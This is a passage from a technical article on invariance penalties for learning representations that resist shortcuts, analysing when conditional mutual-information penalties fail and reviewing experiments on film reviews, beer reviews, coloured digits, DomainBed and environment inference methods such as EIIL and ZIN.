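A similar problem arises when one of the label's parents is missing from the input. Suppose the environment changes a hidden cause U of the label (E → U → Y), and the input contains only another parent, X₁, and a shortcut, X₂. Because of U, X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. The shortcut is a child of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in both.

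| Representation Z | $H(Y\mid Z)$ in nats | $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ in nats |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ (causal parent) | 0.5004 | 0.0079 |
| X₂ (shortcut) | 0.5004 | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.3739 | 0.0058 |

The cause and the shortcut predict equally well in the pooled data, but only the cause has a nonzero penalty. Above a λ of about 22, the objective selects the shortcut alone, so raising λ, the usual response to a suspected shortcut, makes the problem worse here.

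### Environments that the input reveals

Environments often leave visible traces. A dataset may combine photographs, sketches and cartoons, and a glance at a picture tells which of these it is. Suppose a representation contains enough information to identify the environment, so that E is a function of Z. Someone who knows Z then learns nothing from being told E, and

$$H(Y\mid Z,E)=H(Y\mid Z)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(Y;E\mid Z)=0.$$

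The penalty is zero for any such Z, whatever shortcuts it contains. One such Z is the full input X, and no representation leaves less uncertainty about the label than X does. The full input therefore minimises the objective at every λ, so in principle the penalty has no effect.

Suppose the input in the coin example also includes a third feature, the picture's style, which differs between environments. The representation with all three features has an uncertainty of 0.3459 nats and zero penalty, so for every λ it beats the cause X₁, which has an uncertainty of 0.5623 nats. In either style, its best classifier follows the colour X₂ whenever colour and shape disagree. If the classifier treats the test pictures like either of the old styles, it is again right only 10% of the time.

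The same applies to the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals from their scans. If the environment is the hospital, a representation that identifies the hospital has zero penalty, so the penalty could not have discouraged this shortcut.

Partial traces weaken the penalty too, since

$$I(Y;E\mid Z)\le H(E\mid Z).$$

The penalty can't exceed the uncertainty about the environment that remains once Z is known. If two environments are equally common and each value of Z makes one of them 99% likely, the penalty is at most 0.056 nats.

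Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020) describe this loophole for IRM in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*. They assume that the environment can be inferred from the input. They prove that if a representation preserves all the information about the label, so that $p(y\mid z)=p(y\mid x,e)$, the classifier that ERM would choose already satisfies IRM's constraint, which they call "vacuous" in this case.

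The condition also covers some representations that may not identify the environment. Suppose Z is a single number, the log-odds of the label given the full input. For a given value of Z, the label has the same probability in every environment, so the penalty is zero. Restricting the pooled classifier to be linear is therefore a limited defence. A linear classifier on the three raw features can't give the colour a different weight in each style, so the risk gap stays positive. But a non-linear encoder can compute the log-odds and pass them on, and a linear classifier is then optimal in every environment.

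Jin and colleagues met the problem in predicting the properties of molecules, where the environment is the scaffold, the core of a molecule without its side chains. In one toxicity dataset there are 1,600 scaffolds, and 75% of them occur in only one molecule. When each example is its own environment, E carries the same information as X, and the penalty becomes

$$I(Y;X\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X).$$

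When environments are very fine, the penalty is zero only if Z keeps all the information the input contains about the label, including the shortcuts. The penalty then duplicates the ordinary training loss. Jin and colleagues instead impose a stricter constraint by testing a classifier on an environment left out of its training.

Removing all traces of the environment from Z is not a general solution. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) derives the identity

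$$I(Y;E\mid Z)+I(E;Z)=I(E;Z\mid Y)+I(E;Y).$$

The first term on the right is never negative, so if the penalty is zero, $I(E;Z)$ must be at least $I(E;Y)$. When the label is more common in one environment than in another, an invariant representation must carry some information about the environment. In the beer example, the smell sentence carries 0.0051 nats about E, and the smell score carries 0.0032. The loophole is harmful because it lets a representation use environment information to exploit shortcuts, and the penalty alone doesn't distinguish this from legitimate uses of that information.

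### Groups as environments

Some datasets come with group labels instead of environments. Researchers often divide the Waterbirds photographs into four groups by combining the type of bird with the background. These groups are useful for methods that protect the worst-off group, so it's tempting to use them as E. But the group includes the label, so anyone who knows E knows Y:

$$H(Y\mid Z,E)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(Y;E\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z).$$

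If the environments determine the label, the objective becomes $(1+\lambda)H(Y\mid Z)$, which is ordinary training with the loss multiplied by a constant. Lin and colleagues state in a corollary that the causal parents then incur a penalty, and the method can no longer be relied on to identify them. The same happens if each training example has its own environment.

Leaving the label out and using the background alone as E can be worse. Suppose the attribute is a child of the label (X₁ → Y → E) and agrees with it 85% of the time, like X₂ in the pooled coin data. The attribute helps to predict the label even when X₁ is known, so the cause has a penalty of

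$$I(Y;E\mid X_1)=0.5623-0.3545=0.208\text{ nats},$$

or 0.300 bits. A representation that keeps the attribute already contains E and has no penalty. The penalty then punishes the cause and rewards the shortcut. Lin and colleagues accordingly warn against auxiliary information that is a parent or a child of the label.

The next table compares ways of defining E from the same pooled data, with penalties in nats.

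| Definition of E | Penalty on X₁ (cause) | Penalty on X₂ (attribute) | Penalty on both | Choice at large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with 80% and 90% agreement | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0085 | X₁ |
| Label and attribute combined | 0.5623 | 0.4227 | 0.3545 | both |
| Attribute alone | 0.2079 | 0 | 0 | both |
| Whether the attribute matches the label | 0 | 0.4227 | 0.3545 | X₁ |

The last row uses the same annotations as the four groups but merges them into two, according to whether bird and background match. Whether they match is independent of both the label and X₁ in this example, so the cause has zero penalty. But the attribute and whether it matches the label together determine the label, so the shortcut's penalty is as large as it can be. A λ of 0.6 is enough to select the cause, compared with 24.3 for the original environments.

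This works so well only because mismatches are equally common for both labels. If the classes were equally common but 5% of one and 25% of the other were mismatched, 83% of mismatches would be in the second class, and the cause would have a penalty too.

In their simulation with positions in a square, Lin and colleagues also let the inferred environments depend on the input, which contains a child of the label. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 26.0%, compared with 77.2% when the environments depended on the suitable coordinate and 58.9% when they could depend on both the input and the label.

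## Does the penalty work in experiments?

The penalty works well when researchers add a shortcut to the data and vary its strength between the training environments. On natural photographs, its benefit is small and hard to separate from other influences. Most of the direct evidence comes from three papers published between 2020 and 2023. They used small recurrent networks for text and older image networks, so their scores don't show how well current models can perform.

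### Planted punctuation in film reviews

Chang and colleagues used 50,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative, half for training and half for validation and testing. They split the training reviews into two environments and put a comma or a full stop at the start of every sentence. One mark went mostly with positive reviews and the other with negative ones. This pattern held 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test data, so a classifier that relied on the marks would do poorly there.

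The baseline, called RNP, has a selector and a pooled classifier but no environment-aware classifier, which amounts to setting λ to zero.

| | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews where the selector chose a planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| With the penalty | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0% |

This is the penalty's clearest success on record, because the two methods use the same kind of network and differ mainly in the penalty. But the task is also favourable. The marks' reliability varies so much that a representation of the mark alone has a penalty of 0.032 nats, about three times that of the shortcut in the coin example. The words of the review also predict the label better than the marks do, and the marks are right 80% of the time on average. If we treat the words as a single feature that is right 87% of the time, a λ of about 5 is enough to reject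 the marks, compared with 24.3 in the coin example.

Chang and colleagues also chose λ and the length of training using validation reviews in which the marks were unrelated to the label. Both methods used these reviews, but only one had a λ to tune. Building such a validation set requires already knowing the shortcut.

### Natural shortcuts in beer reviews

The beer reviews contain naturally occurring shortcuts, because ratings for appearance, aroma, palate and other aspects tend to rise and fall together across the dataset's 1.5 million reviews. Earlier work avoided the problem by training on subsets with weak correlations, but Chang and colleagues trained on reviews with strong ones.

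The environments in the experiment were based on regression errors, not on brand as in the theoretical example. For each target aspect, a linear regression predicted the aspect's rating from the other ratings, excluding the overall one. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors supplied the first environment, and the next quarter supplied the second. Validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors. Each environment had 5,000 reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels.

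This split makes the shortcuts easy to detect. A small regression error means the other ratings agree with the target rating, so the environments differ in how reliable the other aspects are. The split resembles the earlier one by whether an attribute matches the label, which needed only a small λ. But it uses the label to define the environment, which the causal argument does not generally allow, so even the right sentence may receive a small penalty.

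The selector had to choose one unbroken passage of 10, 20 or 30 words. Chang and colleagues compared these passages with about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the aspect each sentence discusses. They scored the passages by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected words that concern the right aspect) and recall (the share of words concerning that aspect that were selected). They added a second baseline, 3PLAYER, in which another network is trained to predict the label from the words left out, and the selector is trained to make that prediction fail.

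| Aspect and passage length | RNP | 3PLAYER | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance, 20 words | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance, 30 words | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma, 10 words | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma, 20 words | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma, 30 words | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate, 10 words | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
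| Palate, 20 words | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate, 30 words | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

The penalised selector leads in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, aroma with 10 words, 3PLAYER leads by 0.21 points, practically a tie. The penalised selector's advantage is largest for appearance, where the baselines mostly select text about something else. Short passages limit the F1 score of every method. With 10 words on appearance, about half of the words the penalised selector picks concern appearance, but those correct words are only 21% of the ones it should have found.

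The results for palate are less steady. Going from 20 to 30 words cuts the penalised selector's precision from 44% to 27%. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the drop may be noise.

The penalised method found better passages, but on the validation reviews it was less accurate than the best baseline in six of the nine settings, more accurate in two and equally accurate in one. The beer experiment is therefore evidence that the penalty helps to find the right explanation, but not that it makes the classifier more accurate.

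Chang and colleagues also set aside 400 reviews per aspect for a test with crowd workers. The workers saw only the words selected from each review and guessed which aspect those words described. They guessed correctly most often when the penalised selector had chosen the words, at every passage length.

### Why add compression?

Pseudo-invariant features have no penalty in the training environments, so raising λ cannot remove them. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical label and two environments, one with $\sigma^2=1$ and the other with $\sigma^2=2$. The cause X₁ has variance $\sigma^2$, and Y equals X₁ plus noise of the same variance. Y has two effects. X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 10, and X₃ is Y plus noise of variance $\sigma^2-\tfrac12$. Neither effect is invariant alone, but they can be combined into

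$$P=X_3+\frac{X_2}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 1.22\,Y+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{20}$ reduces the variance of the noise in X₂ to one half, which is exactly the amount missing from the variance of X₃'s noise. The variance of Y is $2\sigma^2$, so signal and noise grow in proportion, and the best linear prediction of Y from P is the same in both environments. P therefore has no risk gap under squared error. P would fail in an environment that changed the noise in X₂ or X₃ differently.

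Li and colleagues use the information bottleneck to remove such features. Suppose that every bear in the training pictures has the same outline and the same fur colour. Both features are invariant in training, but if the outline is enough to recognise a bear, a compressed representation can drop the colour without making predictions on the training pictures worse.

Their encoder doesn't output a fixed Z. For each input it outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution and draws Z from it. The full loss is

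$$L_{\text{pooled}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{pooled}}-L_{\text{aware}})+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $r(z)$ is a reference distribution that does not depend on the input. The last term is the average divergence of the encoder's distribution from the reference, and it is never smaller than $I(X;Z)$. If the reference is a standard normal distribution, a feature with mean m and standard deviation s adds

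$$\tfrac12\,(m^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2).$$

A feature that ignores the input can have m = 0 and s = 1, which gives a penalty of zero. A feature with m = 2 and s = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 nats. Each feature the encoder makes precise therefore adds to the penalty, and β sets the penalty's weight in the loss.

Compression can help when the cause makes the shortcut redundant. When the colour X₂ (the shortcut) copies the shape X₁ (the cause) in the coin example, the objective without compression is the same for X₁ alone and for the pair. The pair contains more information about the input, so with any positive β, X₁ alone scores better than the pair. But when β exceeds about 0.19, the compression penalty on X₁ outweighs its contribution to the rest of the objective, and a constant scores best.

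Compression does not help in Li and colleagues' own example. The feature P is a single number, like X₁, but predicting Y from P gives half the squared error of predicting it from X₁, so P is the better predictor for the same amount of retained information. Stronger compression would make the encoder drop the cause, X₁, before the pseudo-invariant feature, P.

### Coloured digits and added lines

Li and colleagues tested their method on two artificial shortcuts. The first associated each of ten digit classes with a colour in training, and the second used lines added to images. Their method did better than IRM on both.

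The paper also tests reduced versions of the loss to see what each part contributed. Two of these versions scored 69.52% and 66.93% on the digit test, and the paper reports the same two scores for the line test. Different images are unlikely to produce the same two results to the hundredth of a point, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. Until someone repeats the ablations, they can't show how much of the success is due to the invariance penalty and how much to compression.

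A June 2021 preprint of the same paper contains a separate comparison of settings on a two-class version of the coloured digits and on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

| λ | β | Coloured digits (accuracy) | Office-Home (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 38.5% | 66.2% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 41.1% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 40.1% | 64.9% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 41.4% | 66.4% |

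Weaker compression gave better results in every case, but the comparison does not include β = 0, so using no compression might have worked even better. On rotated digits, increasing the compression weight tenfold cut accuracy from about 97% to 63%. Raising λ from 1 to 10 improved accuracy slightly on the coloured digits, where colour is a known shortcut, but lowered it by more than a percentage point on Office-Home.

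The coloured-digit scores are also poor in absolute terms, at around 40%. Guessing would be right half the time, and a classifier that used only the digit's shape would be right about 75% of the time. Each score is an average over three test environments, and the colours are reversed in one of them, so scores this low suggest that the classifier still relied heavily on colour.

Li and colleagues also compared their two classifiers with IRM's gradient penalty on these digits and found the classifiers more accurate and more stable in training. Colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. With equal amounts of data from both, colour doesn't predict the label overall, so even ERM would be unlikely to rely on it. The comparison is therefore better evidence about stable training than about removing shortcuts.

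### DomainBed

The usual test on natural images is DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets and common rules for comparing methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, used it to compare ERM with 13 other methods, training 58,000 models in all. Two of the datasets are the coloured and the rotated digits. The others are:

- VLCS, which combines photographs from four older datasets
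- PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches
- Office-Home
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues
- DomainNet, a much larger set of pictures in several styles.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each model on all environments but one and tested it on the one left out. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. They chose the best settings by three rules. ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets is 63.2% with leave-one-environment-out validation and 66.6% with validation on held-out data from the training environments.

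With compression and the invariance penalty together, Li and colleagues report an average of 64.9% under the leave-one-environment-out rule, 1.7 points above ERM. A gain of this size is hard to interpret. The first version of the benchmark paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), reported the same ERM average as 63.8%, so a rerun alone lowered the baseline by 0.6 points. Li and colleagues' preprint reported 65.8% for their method, but the seven scores behind that figure average 65.4%.

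Their published comparison also leaves out the strongest competitor. CORAL, which makes the correlations between features similar in every environment, averages 65.0% under the same rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beats ERM by more than one point, but in their own results CORAL beats it here by 1.8 points. They also found no statistically significant improvement over ERM with the number of runs they had.

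The method's lead over the baselines might have been larger if both had used the same network. On VLCS and PACS, Li and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller image network than the ResNet-50 used for the baseline scores. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz switched ERM from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, its accuracy on PACS fell from 85.5% to 79.1%.

The way researchers choose settings can matter more than the method. On the coloured digits, IRM scores 40.3% and ERM 36.7% under leave-one-environment-out validation. When researchers choose the settings using data from the test environment, IRM reaches 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. IRM therefore has better settings, but leave-one-environment-out validation does not find them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers may also have used test results to decide which range of settings to search, so information about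 the test can leak in even if they follow DomainBed's rules.

### A feature selector instead of more compression

Chen and colleagues argue that compression need not remove pseudo-invariant features. Let C be the causes and F the pseudo-invariant features. They set out to prove that some representation Z, no larger than C but containing part of F, satisfies

$$\lambda I(Y;E\mid Z)+\beta I(X;Z)\;\le\;\lambda I(Y;E\mid C,F)+\beta I(X;C,F).$$

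They build Z from part of C and part of F. Some of the features can't contain more information about the input than all of them, so Z needs no more compression. They also assume that Z has zero invariance penalty because C and F together do.

This argument has three weaknesses. A subset of a zero-penalty set can have a positive penalty, as the copied colour does on its own in the coin example. The inequality also compares Z with C and F together, although the question is whether Z can beat C alone, and it leaves out the prediction loss. The conclusion is still right in general, because features like P in Li and colleagues' example predict better than the cause and remain after compression.

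Their remedy is a small network that sorts the learned features into two groups. For each feature in Z, the selector outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the features by these weights, collected in a vector s, gives the kept part $s\odot Z$, and multiplying them by 1 minus the weights gives the rejected part. The selector minimises

$$L(Y;\,s\odot Z)-\rho\,L\bigl(Y;\,(1-s)\odot Z\bigr),\qquad \rho=0.1,$$

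where L is the loss of predicting the label from that part. The kept features should predict the label well and the rejected ones badly.

The formula comes from two conditional mutual informations. If the causes screen off the pseudo-invariant features, then F gives no further information about the label once C is known, so $I(Y;F\mid C)$ should be small. C is still informative once F is known, so $I(Y;C\mid F)$ should be large. Both contain the term $H(Y\mid C,F)$, which does not depend on how the selector divides the features. Dropping that term leaves $H(Y\mid C)-\rho H(Y\mid F)$, and the two losses are used in place of these entropies.

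Keeping everything is an easy way to satisfy this objective. In the coin example with the copied colour, keeping only the cause gives 0.4992 nats, and keeping both features lowers this to 0.4930. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards mutual information between the kept and rejected parts, so that the rejected part can't be empty. On one of their benchmarks, removing this term lowered accuracy by about two points.

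Training alternates between the selector and the three networks of the original game. The game uses the environments, but the selector's own loss doesn't contain E, so the selector can separate causes from pseudo-invariant features only by how well they predict the label in the pooled data. That works if the causes are the better predictors. But if a pseudo-invariant feature agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments and the cause 75%, a selector that has to reject one of them rejects the cause.

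### Digits with two planted shortcuts

Chen and colleagues built two benchmarks from coloured digits combined with pictures. The task is to name the digit. Its colour serves as the pseudo-invariant feature, and the picture serves as an ordinary shortcut. The pictures come from the CIFAR image collection in one benchmark and COCO in the other. In the two training environments, colour and picture match their assigned classes with probabilities of 100% and 90%. The tests randomise the colours, the pictures or both. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

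| Method | CIFAR, random colours | CIFAR, both random | COCO, random colours | COCO, both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.76 | 10.13 | 11.47 | 9.67 |
| IRM | 53.43 | 50.06 | 54.26 | 47.19 |
| Penalty alone | 65.75 | 60.89 | 61.75 | 51.33 |
| Penalty and selector | 69.23 | 64.40 | 66.42 | 56.16 |
| Penalty and compression | 69.42 | 66.23 | 66.38 | 57.62 |
| All three | 70.54 | 68.37 | 69.59 | 62.35 |

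ERM is about as accurate as guessing among ten digits, while the penalty alone reaches 51% to 66%, an improvement far too large to be noise. As with the film reviews, the planted shortcut is strong and varies between environments, so the penalty can detect it.

The comparison between compression and the selector is less favourable to Chen and colleagues' theory. With random colours, adding the selector improves on the penalty alone by 3.5 points on the CIFAR benchmark and 4.7 on the COCO one, while adding compression improves on it by 3.7 and 4.6. If compression could not remove pseudo-invariant features, it should not do as well as a selector designed to remove them. We would expect these results if shape makes colour redundant, because compression then favours shape.

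Part of the selector's benefit also comes from training with it. On the COCO benchmark with random colours, the penalised network scores 66.42% with the selector and 62.46% when the selector is switched off after training. A network trained without the selector scores 61.75%.

One reason to doubt the exact numbers is that, for four of the seven methods compared, the accuracy without any shift is the same on both benchmarks to the hundredth of a point, even though the benchmarks use different images.

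The accuracies also do not fit the description of the data, in which a quarter of the labels are changed at random before the pictures are matched to them. A classifier that used only shape would then be right at most about 78% of the time. To do much better on data like the training data, a classifier would have to follow the picture when picture and shape disagree, and it would then fail on random pictures. But on the CIFAR benchmark, a classifier trained with the penalty and compression scores 96.76% without a shift and 70.98% with random pictures. Perhaps Chen and colleagues scored the classifiers against the original digits instead of the changed labels. Shape would then determine the label, and neither shortcut would add information about the label once the shape is known, so the benchmark would not contain the two different kinds of shortcut it was meant to combine.

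### The penalty alone on natural images

Chen and colleagues also provide the most direct test of the penalty on natural images, because they ran it with and without compression on DomainBed's five non-digit datasets. The last row of the table gives CORAL's scores, which come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and use the same leave-one-environment-out rule.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
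|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.2 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 61.6 |
| Penalty alone | 77.3 | 83.5 | 66.2 | 44.6 | 35.1 | 61.3 |
| Penalty and selector | 77.3 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 46.1 | 40.1 | 62.9 |
| Penalty and compression | 77.2 | 83.9 | 68.6 | 45.8 | 41.5 | 63.4 |
| All three | 77.6 | 85.8 | 68.8 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 64.4 |
| CORAL | 78.7 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 46.3 | 41.1 | 63.4 |

On average, the penalty alone is slightly worse than ERM, because it is 5.5 points worse on DomainNet. On the first four datasets it is 1.1 points better on average, mostly because of Terra Incognita. IRM also does badly on DomainNet, with 33.5% under the same rule, so large datasets with many classes may be difficult for invariance penalties. The selector helps the penalty alone mainly by improving its DomainNet result.

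Adding compression to the invariance penalty raises the average to 63.4%. The comparison has no row for compression alone, so the results don't show whether the invariance penalty contributes anything. Compression may help for ordinary reasons, such as less overfitting. CORAL reaches the same average without compression or the invariance penalty.

The baselines in this comparison are not consistent. Chen and colleagues state that they used leave-one-environment-out validation, and their ERM scores match DomainBed's scores for that rule. But their scores for IRM and a related method, VREx, match DomainBed's higher scores for validation on the training environments. They list 61.6% for IRM, whereas DomainBed's scores for the stated rule average 59.4%. The penalty alone therefore compares better with IRM than it does in their table.

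The choice of validation rule also matters. Plain ERM averages 63.3% on these five datasets when validated on the training environments, 1.7 points higher than under the stated rule. That gain is nearly as large as the one from adding compression and the invariance penalty under the stated rule. All three components together still beat this ERM score by about one point, but Chen and colleagues give no error margins.

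*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) describes the same pattern for other methods, most of which beat ERM on artificial data such as coloured digits but not on DomainBed's more realistic images. The theory gives some reasons to expect this pattern for the penalty too. In the film reviews and coloured digits, researchers know that the shortcut is strong, that its reliability differs between training environments, and that it fails in the test. None of this is guaranteed for natural photographs. The penalty can have nothing to detect in them, either because a picture's style often reveals its environment or because people usually label photographs by the object itself.

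DomainBed may contain few shortcuts that the penalty could detect, so a weak result there does not prove that the penalty fails to remove them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why a network trained on realistic pictures should be able to classify cartoons at all, and suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities as more useful tests. But DomainBed does show that adding the penalty to an ordinary image classifier does not reliably make it more accurate in new environments.

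### Newer networks and recent tests

A better pretrained network improves accuracy more than any of these penalties does. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ERM's average accuracy rose by 3.7 points. They suspected that accuracy in new environments depends mainly on how well the network already performed on ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain it.

Networks have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, Wizwand's *domain generalization* page, which collects published benchmark results, listed top scores of 96.15% on Office-Home and 88.61% on Terra Incognita. DomainBed's ERM scored 66.5% and 46.1% under the more favourable of its two rules that need no test data. The newer scores come from different methods and possibly different test rules, so they do not show what ERM alone would achieve with a current network. Even so, they show that differences of one or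 two points between methods on ResNet-50 are a poor guide to current performance.

High scores on these datasets have also become harder to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* points out that large web image collections cover many styles and may include the test images. Sketches and cartoons are not a new environment for a network pretrained on them. To test whether networks work in new environments, the paper builds separate training sets of natural and stylised images and trains image-and-text networks on them.

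*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* compares IRM, a relative of the penalty, with ERM on four tasks of predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, with the molecule's scaffold as the environment. IRM had higher average accuracy than ERM on three tasks and lower on one, but most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On one task, for example, IRM scored 86.2% and ERM 81.0%, with standard deviations of 7 and 19 points. A model that gives each environment its own random offset, and averages over such offsets when it predicts, was more accurate than both on all four tasks, scoring from 77.1% to 90.8%.

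This supports the paper's argument that modelling the environment's effect can be better than removing it. The same model also did best on coloured digits, including a version in which colour directly affects the label.

*CARE* (2026), a study of predicting people's intended behaviour, tested several additions to a network trained by comparing examples. Adding IRM alone left accuracy in held-out environments unchanged. Training the network to reconstruct hidden parts of its input raised that accuracy from 76.5% to 77.9%, and combining all the additions raised it to 77.7%. IRM differs from the two-classifier penalty, so neither study tests that penalty directly. A direct test on a current network would train the same pretrained model with the penalty and with ERM, tune both equally, and compare them in environments that pretraining has not covered.

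## Can it be used without environment labels?

The penalty needs an environment label for every training example. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers often merge data from several sources without recording each example's source. Lin and colleagues prove that inferring the environments from the inputs and labels alone can't work in general, because processes with different causes can produce the same pooled data.

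### Two processes with the same pooled data

The pooled data in the coin example consist of four cases:

| Case | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 63.75% |
| Only X₁ matches | 11.25% |
| Only X₂ matches | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% |

In the original process, X₁ is the cause. The mirror-image process starts with X₂ as a fair coin. The label copies X₂ 85% of the time. X₁ is now a child of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. X₁ still agrees with the label 75% of the time on average, so the four shares are the same.

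With recorded environments, the penalty tells the two processes apart. The table gives it in nats.

| Process | Penalty on X₁ | Penalty on X₂ | Penalty on both | Choice at large λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (X₁ is the cause) | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0085 | X₁ |
| Mirror image (X₂ is the cause) | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0039 | X₂ |

Without environment labels, a learning algorithm receives the same data from both processes. It therefore selects the same features for both, and that choice is wrong for at least one of them.

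Theorem 1 in the same paper extends this to any pooled distribution of features and labels. With one cause X₁ and one shortcut X₂, the proof amounts to factoring the distribution in two ways:

$$p(x_1)\,p(y\mid x_1)\,p(x_2\mid y,x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(y\mid x_2)\,p(x_1\mid y,x_2).$$

The left side describes a process that draws the cause, then the label, then the shortcut. The right side describes one that draws X₂ first and X₁ last, so X₂ is the cause. Both sides equal $p(x_1,x_2,y)$, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two processes. If there are several causes, the proof exchanges one of them for the spurious features. A method that works without environment labels must therefore use extra information or assume something about how shortcuts differ from causes.

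Lin and colleagues tested this on the usual coloured digits, where shape is the cause, and on a reversed version, where colour is the cause. In both tests, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They included EIIL, a method designed to infer environments from inputs and labels (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*).

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
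|---|---|---|
| ERM on the cause alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |

On the usual coloured digits, EIIL did as well as IRM without seeing the environment labels. On the reversed version, the cause was the stronger feature, so ERM did well, but EIIL removed the cause and kept the shortcut. A good score on the usual version therefore shows only that a method's assumption suits that benchmark.

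### Learning a partition from an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, relies on an auxiliary variable A, such as the time or place each example was collected. Using A itself as the environment would often be impractical. If A is continuous, like time, almost every example has its own value, so a separate classifier for each value would usually have only one example to learn from.

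ZIN instead trains a small network ρ to sort the examples into K environments. For each value of A, the network outputs K weights that sum to one, and $\rho_k(a)$ is the share of the example that belongs to environment k. Let $L_k$ be the loss with each example weighted by $\rho_k(a)$, q the pooled classifier and $r_k$ the classifier for environment k. The objective is

$$\min_{g,\,q}\;\max_{\rho,\,r_1,\dots,r_K}\;L_{\text{pooled}}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[L_k(q)-L_k(r_k)\bigr].$$

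The sum is the risk gap for the current partition. The network ρ is trained to find the partition with the largest gap, and the encoder g is trained to produce features that keep the gap small even for that partition. Suppose a binary shortcut agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a year and 70% in the second. Splitting the year in the middle gives the shortcut a penalty of 0.114 nats, while splitting it into odd and even days gives almost none, so maximising the gap leads ρ to the mid-year split.

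In their experiments, Lin and colleagues simplify this game. They first train the encoder by ERM while training ρ to maximise the squared gradients that approximate the gap, then freeze ρ and train the encoder with the penalty. They criticise EIIL because its two stages can't be optimised jointly, but their own implementation also fixes the partition before the penalty affects the features. They use two inferred environments by default and find that a larger K makes little difference.

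### Which auxiliary variables are admissible?

With optimal classifiers, the gap can't exceed $I(Y;A\mid Z)$, because ρ(A) contains no more information than A. If the label is independent of A given the causal parents, no partition based on A can penalise those parents. ZIN's identifiability theorem requires this independence, and also requires that at least one partition penalise each shortcut.

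For a photograph, the time, coordinates and temperature may qualify as auxiliary variables, because they can influence the background without changing what makes the label correct. A direct effect of the label does not qualify, and neither does a direct cause that is missing from the input, because each helps to predict the label even when the causes in the input are known. Partitioning the data by such a variable can therefore penalise those causes. Lin and colleagues recommend using as many auxiliary variables as possible, provided that the causes separate them from the label in the causal graph, which takes some knowledge of the graph to check.

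Their Corollary 1 rules out computing the partition from X and Y together, because ρ could then split the examples by label, which would penalise the causes. EIIL has the same problem because it sets each example's weights freely.

In the coin data, splitting by whether X₂ matches the label penalises only X₂, while splitting by whether X₁ matches the label gives X₁ a penalty of 0.5623 nats and X₂ none. Both splits can be made from the same pooled data, so the choice of split decides which feature looks invariant.

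### Results with time, place and personal attributes

The first experiment simulates a shortcut whose reliability changes halfway through the training period, and uses time as the auxiliary variable. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

| Shortcut agrees with label (early, late) | Cause agrees with label | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
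| 99.9%, 70% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 99.9%, 80% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 99.9%, 90% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 99.9%, 70% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 99.9%, 80% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
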